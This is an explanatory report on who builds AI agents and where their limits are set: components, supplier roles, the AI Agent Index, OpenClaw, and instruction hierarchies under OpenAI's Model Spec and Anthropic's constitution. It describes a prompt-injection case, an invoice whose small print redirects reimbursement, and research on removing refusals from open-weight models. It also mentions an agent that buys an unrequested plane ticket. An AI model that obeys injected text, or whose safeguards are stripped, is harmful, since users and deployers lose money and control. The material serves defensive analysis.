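# The AI agent development ecosystem: who builds agents and where their design is decided

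## What is an AI agent made of, and who makes each part?

An AI agent is a system in which a foundation model works toward a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools with limited human involvement. A foundation model is a large trained model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, that companies can build into many products. A tool is a function or outside service the agent can call, such as a file editor, browser, payment service or database.

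On its own, a language model takes in text (and often images) and produces text. Other software has to carry out actions such as opening a file or paying a bill, and much of that software usually comes from organisations other than the one that trained the model. This matters for safety because any limit on what an agent may do has to be built into some part of the system, and whoever makes or configures that part decides whether the limit exists.

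### One expense claim, step by step

Suppose an employee comes back from a business trip with photographs of her receipts and asks an agent to file the claim. The case comes from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an April post by the company that trains the Claude models. In a typical agent the work runs like this:

1. The software around the model sends it a bundle of text and images. The bundle holds standing instructions (say, to flag any item over a hundred dollars), the employee's request, the receipts, and a list of tools with a description of each.
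2. The model returns text. Part of it may be a message to the employee. Part of it may be a tool call, which is a structured request to run one tool with certain inputs: submit an expense, 212 dollars, category "hotel". Nothing has happened in the expense system yet.
3. The surrounding software checks the call. The tool has to be on the list, and a rule may block the action or require the employee's consent. If the call passes, the software forwards it.
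4. The tool acts. The expense system records the claim or rejects it.
5. The software adds the tool's answer to the text so far and sends everything back to the model.

The loop repeats until the model returns a final message or a question instead of another call. In Anthropic's version, the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The model's text so far doesn't include the cap, so the model returns a question asking the employee whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If she agrees, the next round starts with the policy added to the text.

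Anthropic divides an AI agent into four components: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The harness, called scaffolding from here on, is the software around the model that gives it instructions, keeps its memory, passes on its tool calls and enforces limits. The environment is the computers, accounts, data and networks that the agent can reach while it works. For the expense claim, that means the employee's laptop, her login to the expense system and the shared drive. The same agent would reach different data on her personal phone, with different stakes.

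Trivedy (2026) draws the lines differently, counting everything except the model as harness in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a post on the blog of LangChain, a company that sells software for building agents. That division suits an engineer, who has to get all of it running, but it works less well for asking who is responsible for what. It groups the expense system and the employer's network with the scaffolding, though the people who wrote the scaffolding may control neither. No division is uniquely correct. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that a content-moderation service looks like one component to an outside auditor and like a model plus filters plus review queues to someone with inside access.

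Anthropic's reason for keeping the four apart is that a well-trained model remains open to attack through badly configured scaffolding, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. Prompt injection shows how. The term means text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Imagine an invoice among the receipts with a line of small print that directs the reader to change the bank account for reimbursement. The model's training may be enough to make it ignore the line. If not, the scaffolding may still demand the employee's consent, the expense system may refuse account changes from an agent, or the agent's login may lack the rights. The money goes astray only if all of these fail. (Anthropic sells both models and agents, and a view that spreads the work of safety over four components also spreads some of it over Anthropic's customers. The mechanism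 is real all the same.)

### Roles, and why they are not companies

Behind the components stand people and organisations in at least nine roles.

| Role | What the role consists of | In the expense case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Trains a foundation model and releases it or sells access to it | The company whose model reads the receipts |
| Agent builder | Writes the scaffolding and offers the result as an agent or as a kit for making agents | The firm behind the expense assistant |
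| Tool provider | Makes or runs a service that agents call | The vendor of the expense system |
| Keeper of a protocol | Maintains a shared technical standard by which agents connect to tools or to one another | The body that looks after the standard linking assistant and expense system |
| Cloud host | Runs the computers on which the other parts operate | A data-centre company |
| Outside evaluator | Tests a model or agent that it did not build | A security firm that feeds the assistant booby-trapped invoices |
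| Deployer | Puts an agent to work in a particular setting and under its own authority | The employer |
| User | Gives the agent its task | The employee |
| Affected third party | Bears the effects of the agent's actions without having had a part in them | A client whose name is on a dinner bill |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely supported open protocol for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic created it and has since donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes much the same division among suppliers for agents that run in data centres, where a single party rarely controls every part. One party controls the model, others expose tools through protocols such as MCP, the application's owner supplies code and sensitive data, and the cloud company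 hosts the system.

"Upstream" means nearer to the training of the model and "downstream" means nearer to the final use of the agent, so the model developer is upstream of the employer. Tool providers are hard to place in this order. The expense system may have existed for years before any agent called it, and its vendor may not know that one does. Neumann and Singh add that an agent can search for and select a tool while it is running. A deployer therefore cannot always list all the suppliers before the task begins.

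A component is a part of the agent, a role is a job, and one company may fill several roles. If an employer buys a finished assistant from the firm that trained the model, that firm is both model developer and agent builder. If the employer's own programmers write the scaffolding around a rented model, the employer is both agent builder and deployer. A freelancer who uses an agent to file her own expenses is both deployer and user.

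Several organisations can also share one role. The OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, December 2023) describes a scheduling assistant that an outside firm builds on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI is the model developer because it trained GPT-4. It also runs the infrastructure that connects the model to tools, so it shares the role of "system deployer" with the firm that wrote the app. If that firm trains the model further on its own data, it also takes on part of the model developer's role. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, an employer could host the model on its own machines without the developer knowing that the agent exists.

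"Deployer" has different meanings in this literature. Shavit and colleagues use it for whoever builds and operates the system around the model, so the term covers both the agent builder and the employer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use it for intermediaries that adapt a model to a purpose, and note that the EU AI Act's "deployer" is the party they call the user. Below, "deployer" means the employer in the expense case, regardless of who wrote the software.

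### What there is to decide

A design decision is a choice that fixes what an agent can do, what it may do without asking, or what others can see of it. For the expense agent, design decisions include whether it gets a tool that submits claims or only one that saves drafts, and whether the finance department gets a log of its actions, but not the colour of the "submit" button.

A default is the setting that applies unless someone changes it. If the agent builder ships the assistant with "ask before every submission" switched on, an employer that never opens the settings page keeps the builder's choice. Shavit and colleagues also apply the word to behaviour that a developer builds into the model, such as a background assumption that users would rather not spend money. There may be no setting for this kind of default, so the user has to override it by asking for something else.

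An approval step makes the agent wait until a person allows an action. In some of Anthropic's products, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so the employee could let the agent read her calendar freely (to match receipts to travel dates) but require it to show her each claim before sending it. But Shavit and colleagues warned that people who must approve many actions have to decide quickly and consider each one less, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Its coding agent therefore offers a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start.

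A sandbox is an isolated computing space that limits what an agent can reach or damage. The expense agent might open receipts in a sandbox with copies of those files and a connection to the expense system, but no access to the employee's email. A malicious invoice could then corrupt the claim but could not make the agent send out her correspondence. How well a sandbox works depends on the agent inside it, and in 2023 Shavit and colleagues doubted that existing sandboxes could reliably contain highly capable agents.

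Often, more than one actor could have prevented a given harm. In a hypothetical case from the same white paper, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. Four parties could have prevented this, and each can blame the others. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model, the system deployer could have required approval, the user could have withheld the authority to buy things, and the airline could have required a human's consent to the purchase.

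Some actors can influence more agents than others. An airline's rule would bind every agent that tries to buy its tickets, whereas a user's caution protects only that user. Leverage here means one actor's power to change the behavior of agents that others build or run. To use leverage well, or to judge how someone else uses it, people need information about the other parts of the agent. One source is the system card, a developer's published report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a model or agent.

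### Earlier maps of the supply chain

Researchers began to map these relationships before agents were common, so the early maps leave out some of the roles above. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of assets that, by March 2023, contained 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them. Dependencies between assets also create dependencies between companies. For example, Microsoft depends on OpenAI because the Bing search engine depends on GPT-4. The paper lists roles from data creators and data curators through compute and hardware providers to foundation model developers, application developers and end users. This list covers the making of models in more detail than the nine roles above, but less of what happens afterwards. It has no tool provider, protocol keeper or outside evaluator, and it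 does not separate deployers from application developers. Bommasani and colleagues expected more roles to appear as the business matured.

The next maps came from people concerned with accountability. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, described an "accountability horizon", a limit on how much of the chain those within it can see. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, set out seven arrangements taken from the Centre for European Policy Studies. They include a company that builds everything in-house, one that queries another firm's model through a restricted interface, and one that buys code and trains a model with it. Brown distinguishes developers, deployers and end users, and adds "assurance intermediaries", such as auditors or law firms that take on some of the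 risk management by contract. This last group covers the outside evaluator. He defines end users as the people or businesses that a system ultimately affects, which puts the employee who files the claim in the same group as the client on the dinner bill. None of the seven arrangements separately identifies the provider of an outside service that the system operates as it works.

OpenAI's white paper, published six months later, was about agents from the start. Its three main parties are the model developer, the system deployer and the user, and it mentions compute providers and third parties in passing. Companies whose services the agent calls appear only as third parties, along with anyone else the agent deals with. The paper has no category for organizations that maintain protocols or for outside evaluators. Shavit and colleagues called the scheme simplified and declined to treat it as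 a rule for assigning responsibility, which they thought would vary with context. For example, the doctor might bear more responsibility for a diagnostic agent used in a hospital, while the app's developer might bear more if the same agent were a consumer app.

Later work has filled some of the gaps. Reed and colleagues add the "recipient", who experiences the AI's action but has no part in producing it, and they allow for several deployers in one chain. None of their four roles is specific to tool providers. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) made by far the largest map in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, using organisations rather than assets as nodes. Starting from 36 foundation model providers, they collected over 13,000 public documents and used a language model to extract the relationships in them. After filtering, the map contained 4,520 organisations. They checked 50 of the relationships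 by hand. Of these, 45 matched the source on every point, one had the wrong status, and the source could not be checked for the other four.

Their list of roles includes chip makers, investors, universities, standards bodies and evaluation firms, and it spreads agent builders and tool providers across broad headings such as "tooling" and "application builders". Their analysis filters out individual people, so it would leave out both the employee and the client. Coverage is also thinnest for companies far from the big model providers, and these include many tool makers. The dataset sorts relationships into 17 types, including investment, ownership, provision and regulation, but no type marks which of two linked companies sets a default or an approval step.

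## Which companies build agents, and how many roles does each hold?

A map of deals between organisations shows who supplies whom, but little about the finished products. The main source on those is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, in which Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 AI agents chosen from 95 candidates. For each agent, they tried to fill in 45 fields, from the developer's legal name to the ways a user can stop the agent in the middle of a task. The snapshot dates from 31 December 2025.

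To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer rather than only hold a conversation, and handle loosely worded tasks. It also needed evidence of importance, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least a billion dollars. It had to be a public product that people without programming skills could use for general-purpose work.

That last condition excludes many agents. GitHub Copilot's agent is missing because it only writes code, whereas Claude Code qualifies because people can also use it for other tasks. Harvey, an agent for lawyers, was a candidate but is not among the 30. The Index also excludes kits that only programmers can use and agents that a company runs only for its own staff. It therefore does not cover employers whose own programmers write the scaffolding around a rented model, or the agents that AI laboratories use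 internally, which Staufer and colleagues consider much more opaque than the public ones.

The Index also depends on what companies chose to publish. Seven of its authors read documentation, websites and governance documents, and sometimes tried a demo, but they did not test how the agents behave. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. A blank field does not confirm an absence, and they may have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and counted four substantive replies out of a possible 30. So the Index is good evidence of what each company sells, but weaker evidence of what happens inside the company.

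### Thirty products from 22 companies

Twelve of the products are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent, Manus and Claude Code. Five work mainly by operating a browser, a computer or a phone. The other 13 are enterprise products that businesses use to automate their own processes, usually by arranging steps on a visual canvas. The categories overlap slightly. The AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use, whose agent operates web browsers, as an enterprise product, while the paper's discussion of autonomy treats it as a browser agent.

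The 30 products listed on the website come from 22 companies. OpenAI has five (ChatGPT, ChatGPT Agent, the Atlas browser, Codex and Agent Builder), Google has three, Anthropic and Perplexity have two each, and the other 18 companies have one each. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which also train leading models, therefore account for a third of the products.

Companies incorporated in the United States make 21 of the 30 agents, and companies incorporated in China make five. The other four come from Germany (SAP and n8n), Norway (Opera) and the Cayman Islands (Manus). Where a company is incorporated affects which regulator has authority over it, though in Manus's case it is probably a poor guide to where people work.

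Twenty-three products are fully closed. The developers of the other seven, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, publish the source code of their scaffolding. Anyone can read how Codex asks for consent before it runs a command, but the OpenAI model that proposes the command is closed.

### Whose models they use

According to Staufer and colleagues, only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the others relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Taken at face value, this means that the builders of 15 of the Index's 30 products also trained the model, while the builders of the other 15 use another company's.

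The split is probably less clear than that. Cen and colleagues count IBM and Microsoft among their 36 model providers, so a company can train models and still sell an agent that mainly uses another company's models. Staufer and colleagues also write that nearly all of the 30 agents rely on the three model families, but if the five Chinese products run only on Chinese models, at most 25 do.

Many products rely on the same few model suppliers, so an outage, a price rise or a drop in a model's safety can affect many agents at once, including those whose builders changed nothing. Nine of the 13 enterprise products let the customer choose among models from different providers, which helps if one supplier has an outage but not if all the leading models share a weakness. Staufer and colleagues also see an advantage in this concentration, because evaluators can focus on a handful of models. But they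 add that testing only the model leaves out an agent's tools and degree of autonomy.

### Four patterns of control

Companies divide the work differently for each of three products in the Index. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, adds a fourth arrangement. The first three rows below describe those products at the end of 2025, and individual settings may have changed since.

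| Agent | What its builder controls | What its builder sees but does not control | What its builder neither sees nor controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Model, scaffolding and the virtual computer on which the agent works | The setting in which the customer uses it | How outside websites and services work behind their pages |
| Comet (Perplexity) | Browser and scaffolding | The web pages that the browser opens | The training of rented models; how websites work behind their pages |
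| Breeze (HubSpot) | Templates, scaffolding and choice of model | Part of what customers do with their agents | The training of the model; the rest of the customers' use |
| OpenClaw (its maintainers) | The published code and its defaults | Add-ons and problems that people make public | The model's training; each user's machine, data and settings |

**ChatGPT Agent** comes closest to having a single maker. If it tends to order the wrong item, OpenAI can train the model differently, rewrite its instructions or add an approval step, and it can test all these changes together. A company that builds a chat agent on another company's model can't do all of this. But with ChatGPT Agent, there is no second company between the model and the product with its own reasons to check OpenAI's work.

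OpenAI still doesn't control the websites its agent visits. A shop decides what its checkout page accepts. To help the shop recognise the agent, OpenAI has it attach a digital signature to each web request, which the shop can check against a published key. No other agent in the Index did this.

**Comet** is a web browser with an agent inside. Perplexity isn't among the companies that the Index credits with their own models, so it depends on others upstream. Downstream it has something that many agent builders lack, which is direct access to the place where the agent works. The browser can reach the pages and connected services that its user can reach. (What the software can reach and what Perplexity's staff can see are different things, and the Index does not separate them.)

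The owners of those websites may have no relationship with Perplexity. Amazon objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent, threatened legal action and then filed a complaint in a US federal court in 2025. Perplexity argues that an assistant that fetches a page for someone works just as a human assistant would. The dispute is about whether the visitor is the user or Perplexity. A website's rules for automated visitors arguably don't apply if the visitor is the user, but if it is Perplexity, the website can reasonably expect the agent to announce itself and to stay out when told to.

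**Breeze** belongs to HubSpot, which sells business software. HubSpot supplies templates, and the customer fills them in, grants permissions and chooses what triggers the agent. Breeze runs on an OpenAI model, and the customer can't choose another. By default the agent needs approval to act, but customers can change this, and an agent triggered by a change to a record can work in the background without approval.

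Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of the platform and the business that uses it. HubSpot can't foresee every use. Its customer can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't inspect much of it either, because it belongs to OpenAI. Staufer and colleagues suggest that such gaps in knowledge can lead to more robust solutions, presumably because neither side can assume the other has been careful. They give no evidence for this, and it seems just as likely that each side assumes the other has set the limit.

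OpenAI appears in two of these three cases. It can add an approval step to ChatGPT Agent, but with Breeze it can only change how the model behaves or the terms on which it sells access.

### OpenClaw, an agent without a single builder

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, built OpenClaw in November 2025 while using AI coding tools to organise his digital life. He first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot. IBM's *OpenClaw* describes a program that runs on the user's hardware, connects to apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and can manage email, update calendars and run commands. The user supplies the model. Outlook Business reported in *Peter Steinberger* that people in China paired the program with models such as DeepSeek's, and that its code page drew about two million visitors in one week.

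At least four parties decide how one copy of OpenClaw behaves. The maintainers write the scaffolding. Other people write "skills", add-ons that extend what the agent can do. A model developer supplies the model, often without a special arrangement with the project. The person who installs the program chooses the model and the skills and decides which accounts to connect, so that person is both deployer and user, and to some extent agent builder.

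Responsibility for the early security problems is also divided among several roles. Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* (2026) lists vulnerabilities, exposed and badly configured installations, susceptibility to prompt injection, and malicious skills. Maintainers are responsible for fixing vulnerabilities in the code. Whoever runs a badly configured installation is mainly responsible for it, although better defaults would help. Resistance to prompt injection depends on both the model and the scaffolding. Malicious skills come from their authors, and improving the model would not remove them from circulation. China's industry ministry directed its warning at improperly configured open-source agents, which places responsibility mainly on the people who install them.

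Steinberger treated the difficulty of installing OpenClaw as a safeguard. In an AFP interview that Dawn published as *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming*, he said he had deliberately not made installation simpler, so that people would stop and learn what prompt injection is. He worried about a "cottage industry" of companies that sell easier installation. These companies form a fifth party, and they could undo his choice without his agreement, since anyone may package open-source software. The project has since simplified setup itself, so the original safeguard of making people read first lasted less than a year. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported in September that the new version changed the installation process along with memory, skills, plugins and security. A simpler setup can be just as safe if the maintainers use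 it to choose good defaults.

IBM researcher Kaoutar El Maghraoui argued that OpenClaw challenges the belief that one provider must control an agent's model, memory, tools and security to make it reliable and safe. OpenClaw's popularity is evidence that an agent without a single controlling provider can be useful, but not that it is safe. El Maghraoui warned that a capable agent without proper controls could create major vulnerabilities, especially at work. She expected the lasting products to combine open parts with tighter integration where security requires it.

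The parties also overlap. In February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. In his post, *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future*, he promised that the project would move to a foundation, stay open and independent, and support more models and companies. He also wrote that OpenAI already sponsored the project and had committed to giving him time for it. So one of the model suppliers also pays the founder's salary and helps fund the scaffolding. The project could still be independent, but OpenAI has an interest in it that other model suppliers may not have.

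In September 2026, Watt announced in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (2026) that Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, would also contribute to the foundation's governance and security. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026), a machine-written notice of a November interview, names Vincent Koc, an early maintainer, as the foundation's chief architect. OpenClaw is still being developed, and its release notes for *v2026.10.1* (2026) list a way to discover installed skills and support for MCP Apps.

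### How concentrated is the supply?

The Index counts products, so it can't show how much business the companies behind them do with each other. Cen and colleagues' map of documented ties is a closer measure, although it covers AI in general rather than agents. Google has the most ties (1,345), followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The same five lead in a slightly different order if the count includes only ties in which one organisation supplies another.

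To measure concentration they use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard tool of competition authorities. It takes each company's share of the total, squares it and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 0.1 for ten companies with equal shares and 1 for a monopoly. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of companies with equal shares that would be just as concentrated.

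| Ties between companies | Companies | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies | Share held by the top tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51 | 80% |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 28 | 85% |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 0.054 | 18 | 86% |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38 | 71% |

Models and computing look highly concentrated, but the search method contributes to this. Each month's searches paired the name of one of the 36 model providers with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition", so they picked up ties for a listed provider that they would miss for an equally busy company off the list. Cen and colleagues take the figure of 28 for models, which is below 36, as a sign of concentration and of fairly good coverage, but it might partly reflect their starting with 36 names.

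The shares count relationships rather than sales, so a small pilot project can count as much as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues think shares of revenue would probably be more concentrated, which is plausible because the biggest contracts are so much larger than the others.

Their claim that concentration is rising is more doubtful. Two of their measures support it. The share of the top tenth rose over the whole period, despite a fall in 2023, and so did the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one company has everything. But the equivalent number of equal companies, which they define as higher when the distribution is more even, also rose. Many newcomers with one or two ties each could produce this combination. The data show that a few companies are very well connected, but not whether their lead is growing.

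### Companies that hold several roles

The most connected companies are hard to place in a single role. Google trains models, has three agents in the Index and rents out computing. In one entry in Cen and colleagues' dataset, OpenAI offers its models through Google Cloud. Google and Anthropic appear together in 44 of the dataset's 48 months. Their ties include investment, supply and partnership, but they also sell competing agents.

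Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and sells its own tool for building agents, Copilot Studio. One commentator wrote in April 2026 that the partnership had become transactional rather than exclusive.

Other companies in the Index took on new roles during 2026, according to the dataset's machine-written descriptions of news reports. The Index lists Salesforce as an agent builder because of its product Agentforce. In September 2026, Salesforce had a partnership with Anthropic that lets businesses use Claude as the interface while their data stay in Salesforce's systems. Anthropic supplies the agent, and Salesforce acts more like a tool provider that protects the records. Salesforce's investment arm had put money into Anthropic in 2023 and 2025. In August 2026, IBM, which builds agents under the name watsonx Orchestrate,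 began adding OpenAI's models and Codex agent to the platform its consultants use for clients.

Mergers can bring several roles under one owner. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX now has the models, a large service that offers them to users, and much of the computing they depend on.

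## What does the model developer settle for everyone who builds on the model?

When an agent builder rents its model, as HubSpot does for Breeze, the model developer has already decided a good deal about what the finished agent will refuse, whose instructions it will follow and which customers can use the model's full capabilities.

### Training

A model's training affects every product that uses it, without any work by the people who build those products. Refusals are a familiar example. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb. The model should decline, and no builder or user can change that.

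Agents also need to stop and ask at the right moments. Anthropic trains Claude to do this by constructing ambiguous tasks and reinforcing the choice to pause rather than guess. The question about the company's shared drive in the expense case is an example of the behaviour it wants. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This is weak evidence that the training works, because it compares kinds of task rather than models with and without the training, and asking more questions doesn't show that Claude asked the right ones.

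The developer also has to choose a default, for everyone, for how often an agent pauses to check with the user. An agent that pauses often enough for a bank transfer will probably annoy someone who wants holiday photographs sorted. Builders can adjust the default with their own instructions.

OpenAI's latest examples are quite detailed. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user tells the agent to get a 150-dollar flight change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The agent may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another example, a user lets the agent pay a supplier's recurring invoices under 5,000 dollars without asking, but the agent may still have to stop if there is a question about the bank details. A builder could write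 rules like these itself, but it would first have to anticipate the situations they cover.

Anthropic also trains Claude to recognise prompt injection, monitors live traffic for attacks and has outside testers attack its systems. It acknowledges that the industry has no rigorous standard test for comparing how well agents resist injection. Each company uses its own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results. A builder choosing between two models therefore has to rely largely on the developers' own reports or run its own tests.

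The same caution applies to the published rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A builder can therefore learn from the rules how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but not how often they behave that way.

### Whose instruction wins

An agent takes instructions from several parties, and they will sometimes disagree. The model developer decides in advance which of them should prevail.

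OpenAI does this through a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition of October 2025, has five levels of authority:

1. **Root** rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies. Nobody can override them in a conversation.
2. **System** rules also come only from OpenAI, which can vary them with the product or with a user's age.
3. **Developer** instructions come from companies that use OpenAI's programming interface. These are agent builders, or deployers that write their own instructions.
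4. **User** instructions come from the person giving the task.
5. **Guidelines** are weak defaults that context alone can override. Asking the model to speak like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

OpenAI also sets some defaults at the developer and user levels, which people at those levels can explicitly override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless someone at a higher level delegates it to them.

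OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier one and found the hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

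However, one former root rule, that the model should control and communicate side effects, is now at user level, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported from the changelog. Users can now explicitly override it, and so can builders, who rank above them. The change made thezvi "sad", but he passed on an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. The new edition keeps a related rule at root level that the model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

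Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It puts Anthropic first, then "operators" (roughly what OpenAI calls developers), then users, in a rough order of trust rather than a strict hierarchy. Operators can change Claude's defaults and widen or narrow what users may change, but they cannot turn Claude against users. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, whatever the operator wants, so they can look elsewhere. In thezvi's reading, OpenAI relies on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

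| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a deployer may switch on or off | Defaults at developer, user and guideline level | Claude's defaults, within Anthropic's policies, and how much users may change |
| What a user may change | Defaults at user and guideline level, unless the deployer has ruled it out | Defaults that the deployer leaves open |
| What nobody downstream can change | Root and system rules | "Hard constraints", such as the ban on serious help with weapons that could cause mass casualties |
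| How the model should treat instructions in web pages, files and tool results | As having no authority, unless a higher level delegates some | As information to take into account, not commands |

In this table, "deployer" means a company that writes its own instructions to the model. An employer that buys a finished agent and only fills in a settings page has as much of a deployer's authority as the agent builder passes on.

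Suppose the employer's instructions require the employee to confirm any expense claim over $100. She is in a hurry and tells the agent to submit everything without asking her. One of the receipts is for a $212 hotel room.

The Model Spec places the employer's rule at developer level and her instruction at user level. They conflict over the hotel, so the employer's rule takes precedence and the model should ask her to confirm. The model can still submit her $30 taxi receipt, since the rule doesn't cover it.

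Under the constitution, Claude should first consider whether the conflict is real or the employer failed to anticipate the request. Requiring confirmation for larger claims has an obvious business purpose. Anthropic also wants Claude to apply more scrutiny to requests that loosen its behaviour than to requests that make it more careful. Claude should therefore ask about the hotel too, but it reaches that conclusion by judging what the employer would want, not just by comparing ranks.

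The texts differ more when the employer misbehaves, for example by instructing the agent to tell employees that rejected claims have been paid. Anthropic's constitution rules out deceiving users in ways that damage their interests, even on an operator's orders. OpenAI makes a firm promise only for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, where customisation should never override anything above guideline level. It encourages other companies to do the same but does not require it. The employee therefore has less of an explicit guarantee with an OpenAI model, though the model may still refuse to lie because honesty is one of the Spec's five values, and OpenAI's usage policies set separate expectations for its customers.

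Either ranking works only if the model can tell whose words it is reading, which depends partly on the builder. In OpenAI's format, the application labels each message as coming from the developer, the user, a tool and so on. An invoice's small print about a new bank account has no authority if the invoice arrives as a tool result, but it looks like a request from the employee if careless scaffolding pastes the invoice into her message as plain text. The model developer can't fix this on its own, and the model may not be able to tell whether there is a user separate from the builder.

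OpenAI may add system messages that a builder doesn't know exist, and the builder may not receive the model's hidden reasoning either. If the agent ignores one of the builder's instructions, the builder may be unable to see the instruction that overrode it.

### Who gets which version

A developer that runs its model on computers it controls can add safeguards outside the model. One kind is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks those it identifies as dangerous. The developer can also check who its customers are and reserve some capabilities for a select group.

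Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Two builders could therefore use the same trained parameters and end up with agents that have different limits. Anyone assessing an agent needs to know both the underlying model and which safeguards came with it. OpenAI made a similar division when it released GPT-6 Astra the same month. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber capabilities.

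A security firm hired by a company and a criminal may send exactly the same request to find a way into the company's server, and training alone can't teach a model to tell them apart. Restricted access helps because the developer checks the account, which adds information from outside the conversation. This works best when the customer is also the user. If the customer is a builder with thousands of users, the developer has checked the builder but not necessarily any of the users. The developer can still put pressure on the builder because it can withdraw the builder's access.

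Hosting the model also lets the developer correct mistakes quickly. If attackers find a new trick that gets past Claude's training, Anthropic can start blocking it in live traffic before training a better model. Builders get this protection without changing their code, but they also have to accept any mistakes in the new safeguard, such as a classifier that blocks legitimate work.

### What changes when people download the model

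Most of these controls depend on the developer running the model. OpenClaw, for example, was paired with DeepSeek's open-weight models in early 2026. A user with a powerful enough computer can run both at home, and DeepSeek then can't screen the requests or check who is sending them.

| Control | If the developer hosts the model | After someone downloads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusals, pauses and ranking of instructions | Present in every product | Present at first, but the new holder can train them away |
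| System messages from the developer | The developer can add them at any time | Absent |
| Classifiers and monitoring | The developer runs them | Absent, unless the new holder installs some |
| Account checks and restricted tiers | The developer decides who gets access | No effect on existing copies |
| Corrections | The developer can apply them for everyone | Each holder decides whether to install a newer version |
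| Withdrawal of access | Possible | Impossible for existing copies |

How long the training survives depends on who has the model. Someone who just wants help with email has little reason to tamper with it, but tampering can be fairly easy. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, it found a single direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that controlled whether the model refused. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests but preserved most of their other abilities. Newer models may be harder to alter this way, but anyone who holds the weights can keep trying indefinitely without the developer noticing.

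When OpenAI released its open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025, it warned that determined attackers could train the models to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to revoke access or add further safeguards.

Open-weight agents can still have safeguards. A cloud company or employer that runs a downloaded model can add its own classifiers and account checks, and it then makes choices that the developer would otherwise make. It also gains some stability, since the developer can't suddenly change the model its product runs on. But these safeguards do little to stop a malicious user, who can run her own copy without them.

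### How much of safety can the model developer settle?

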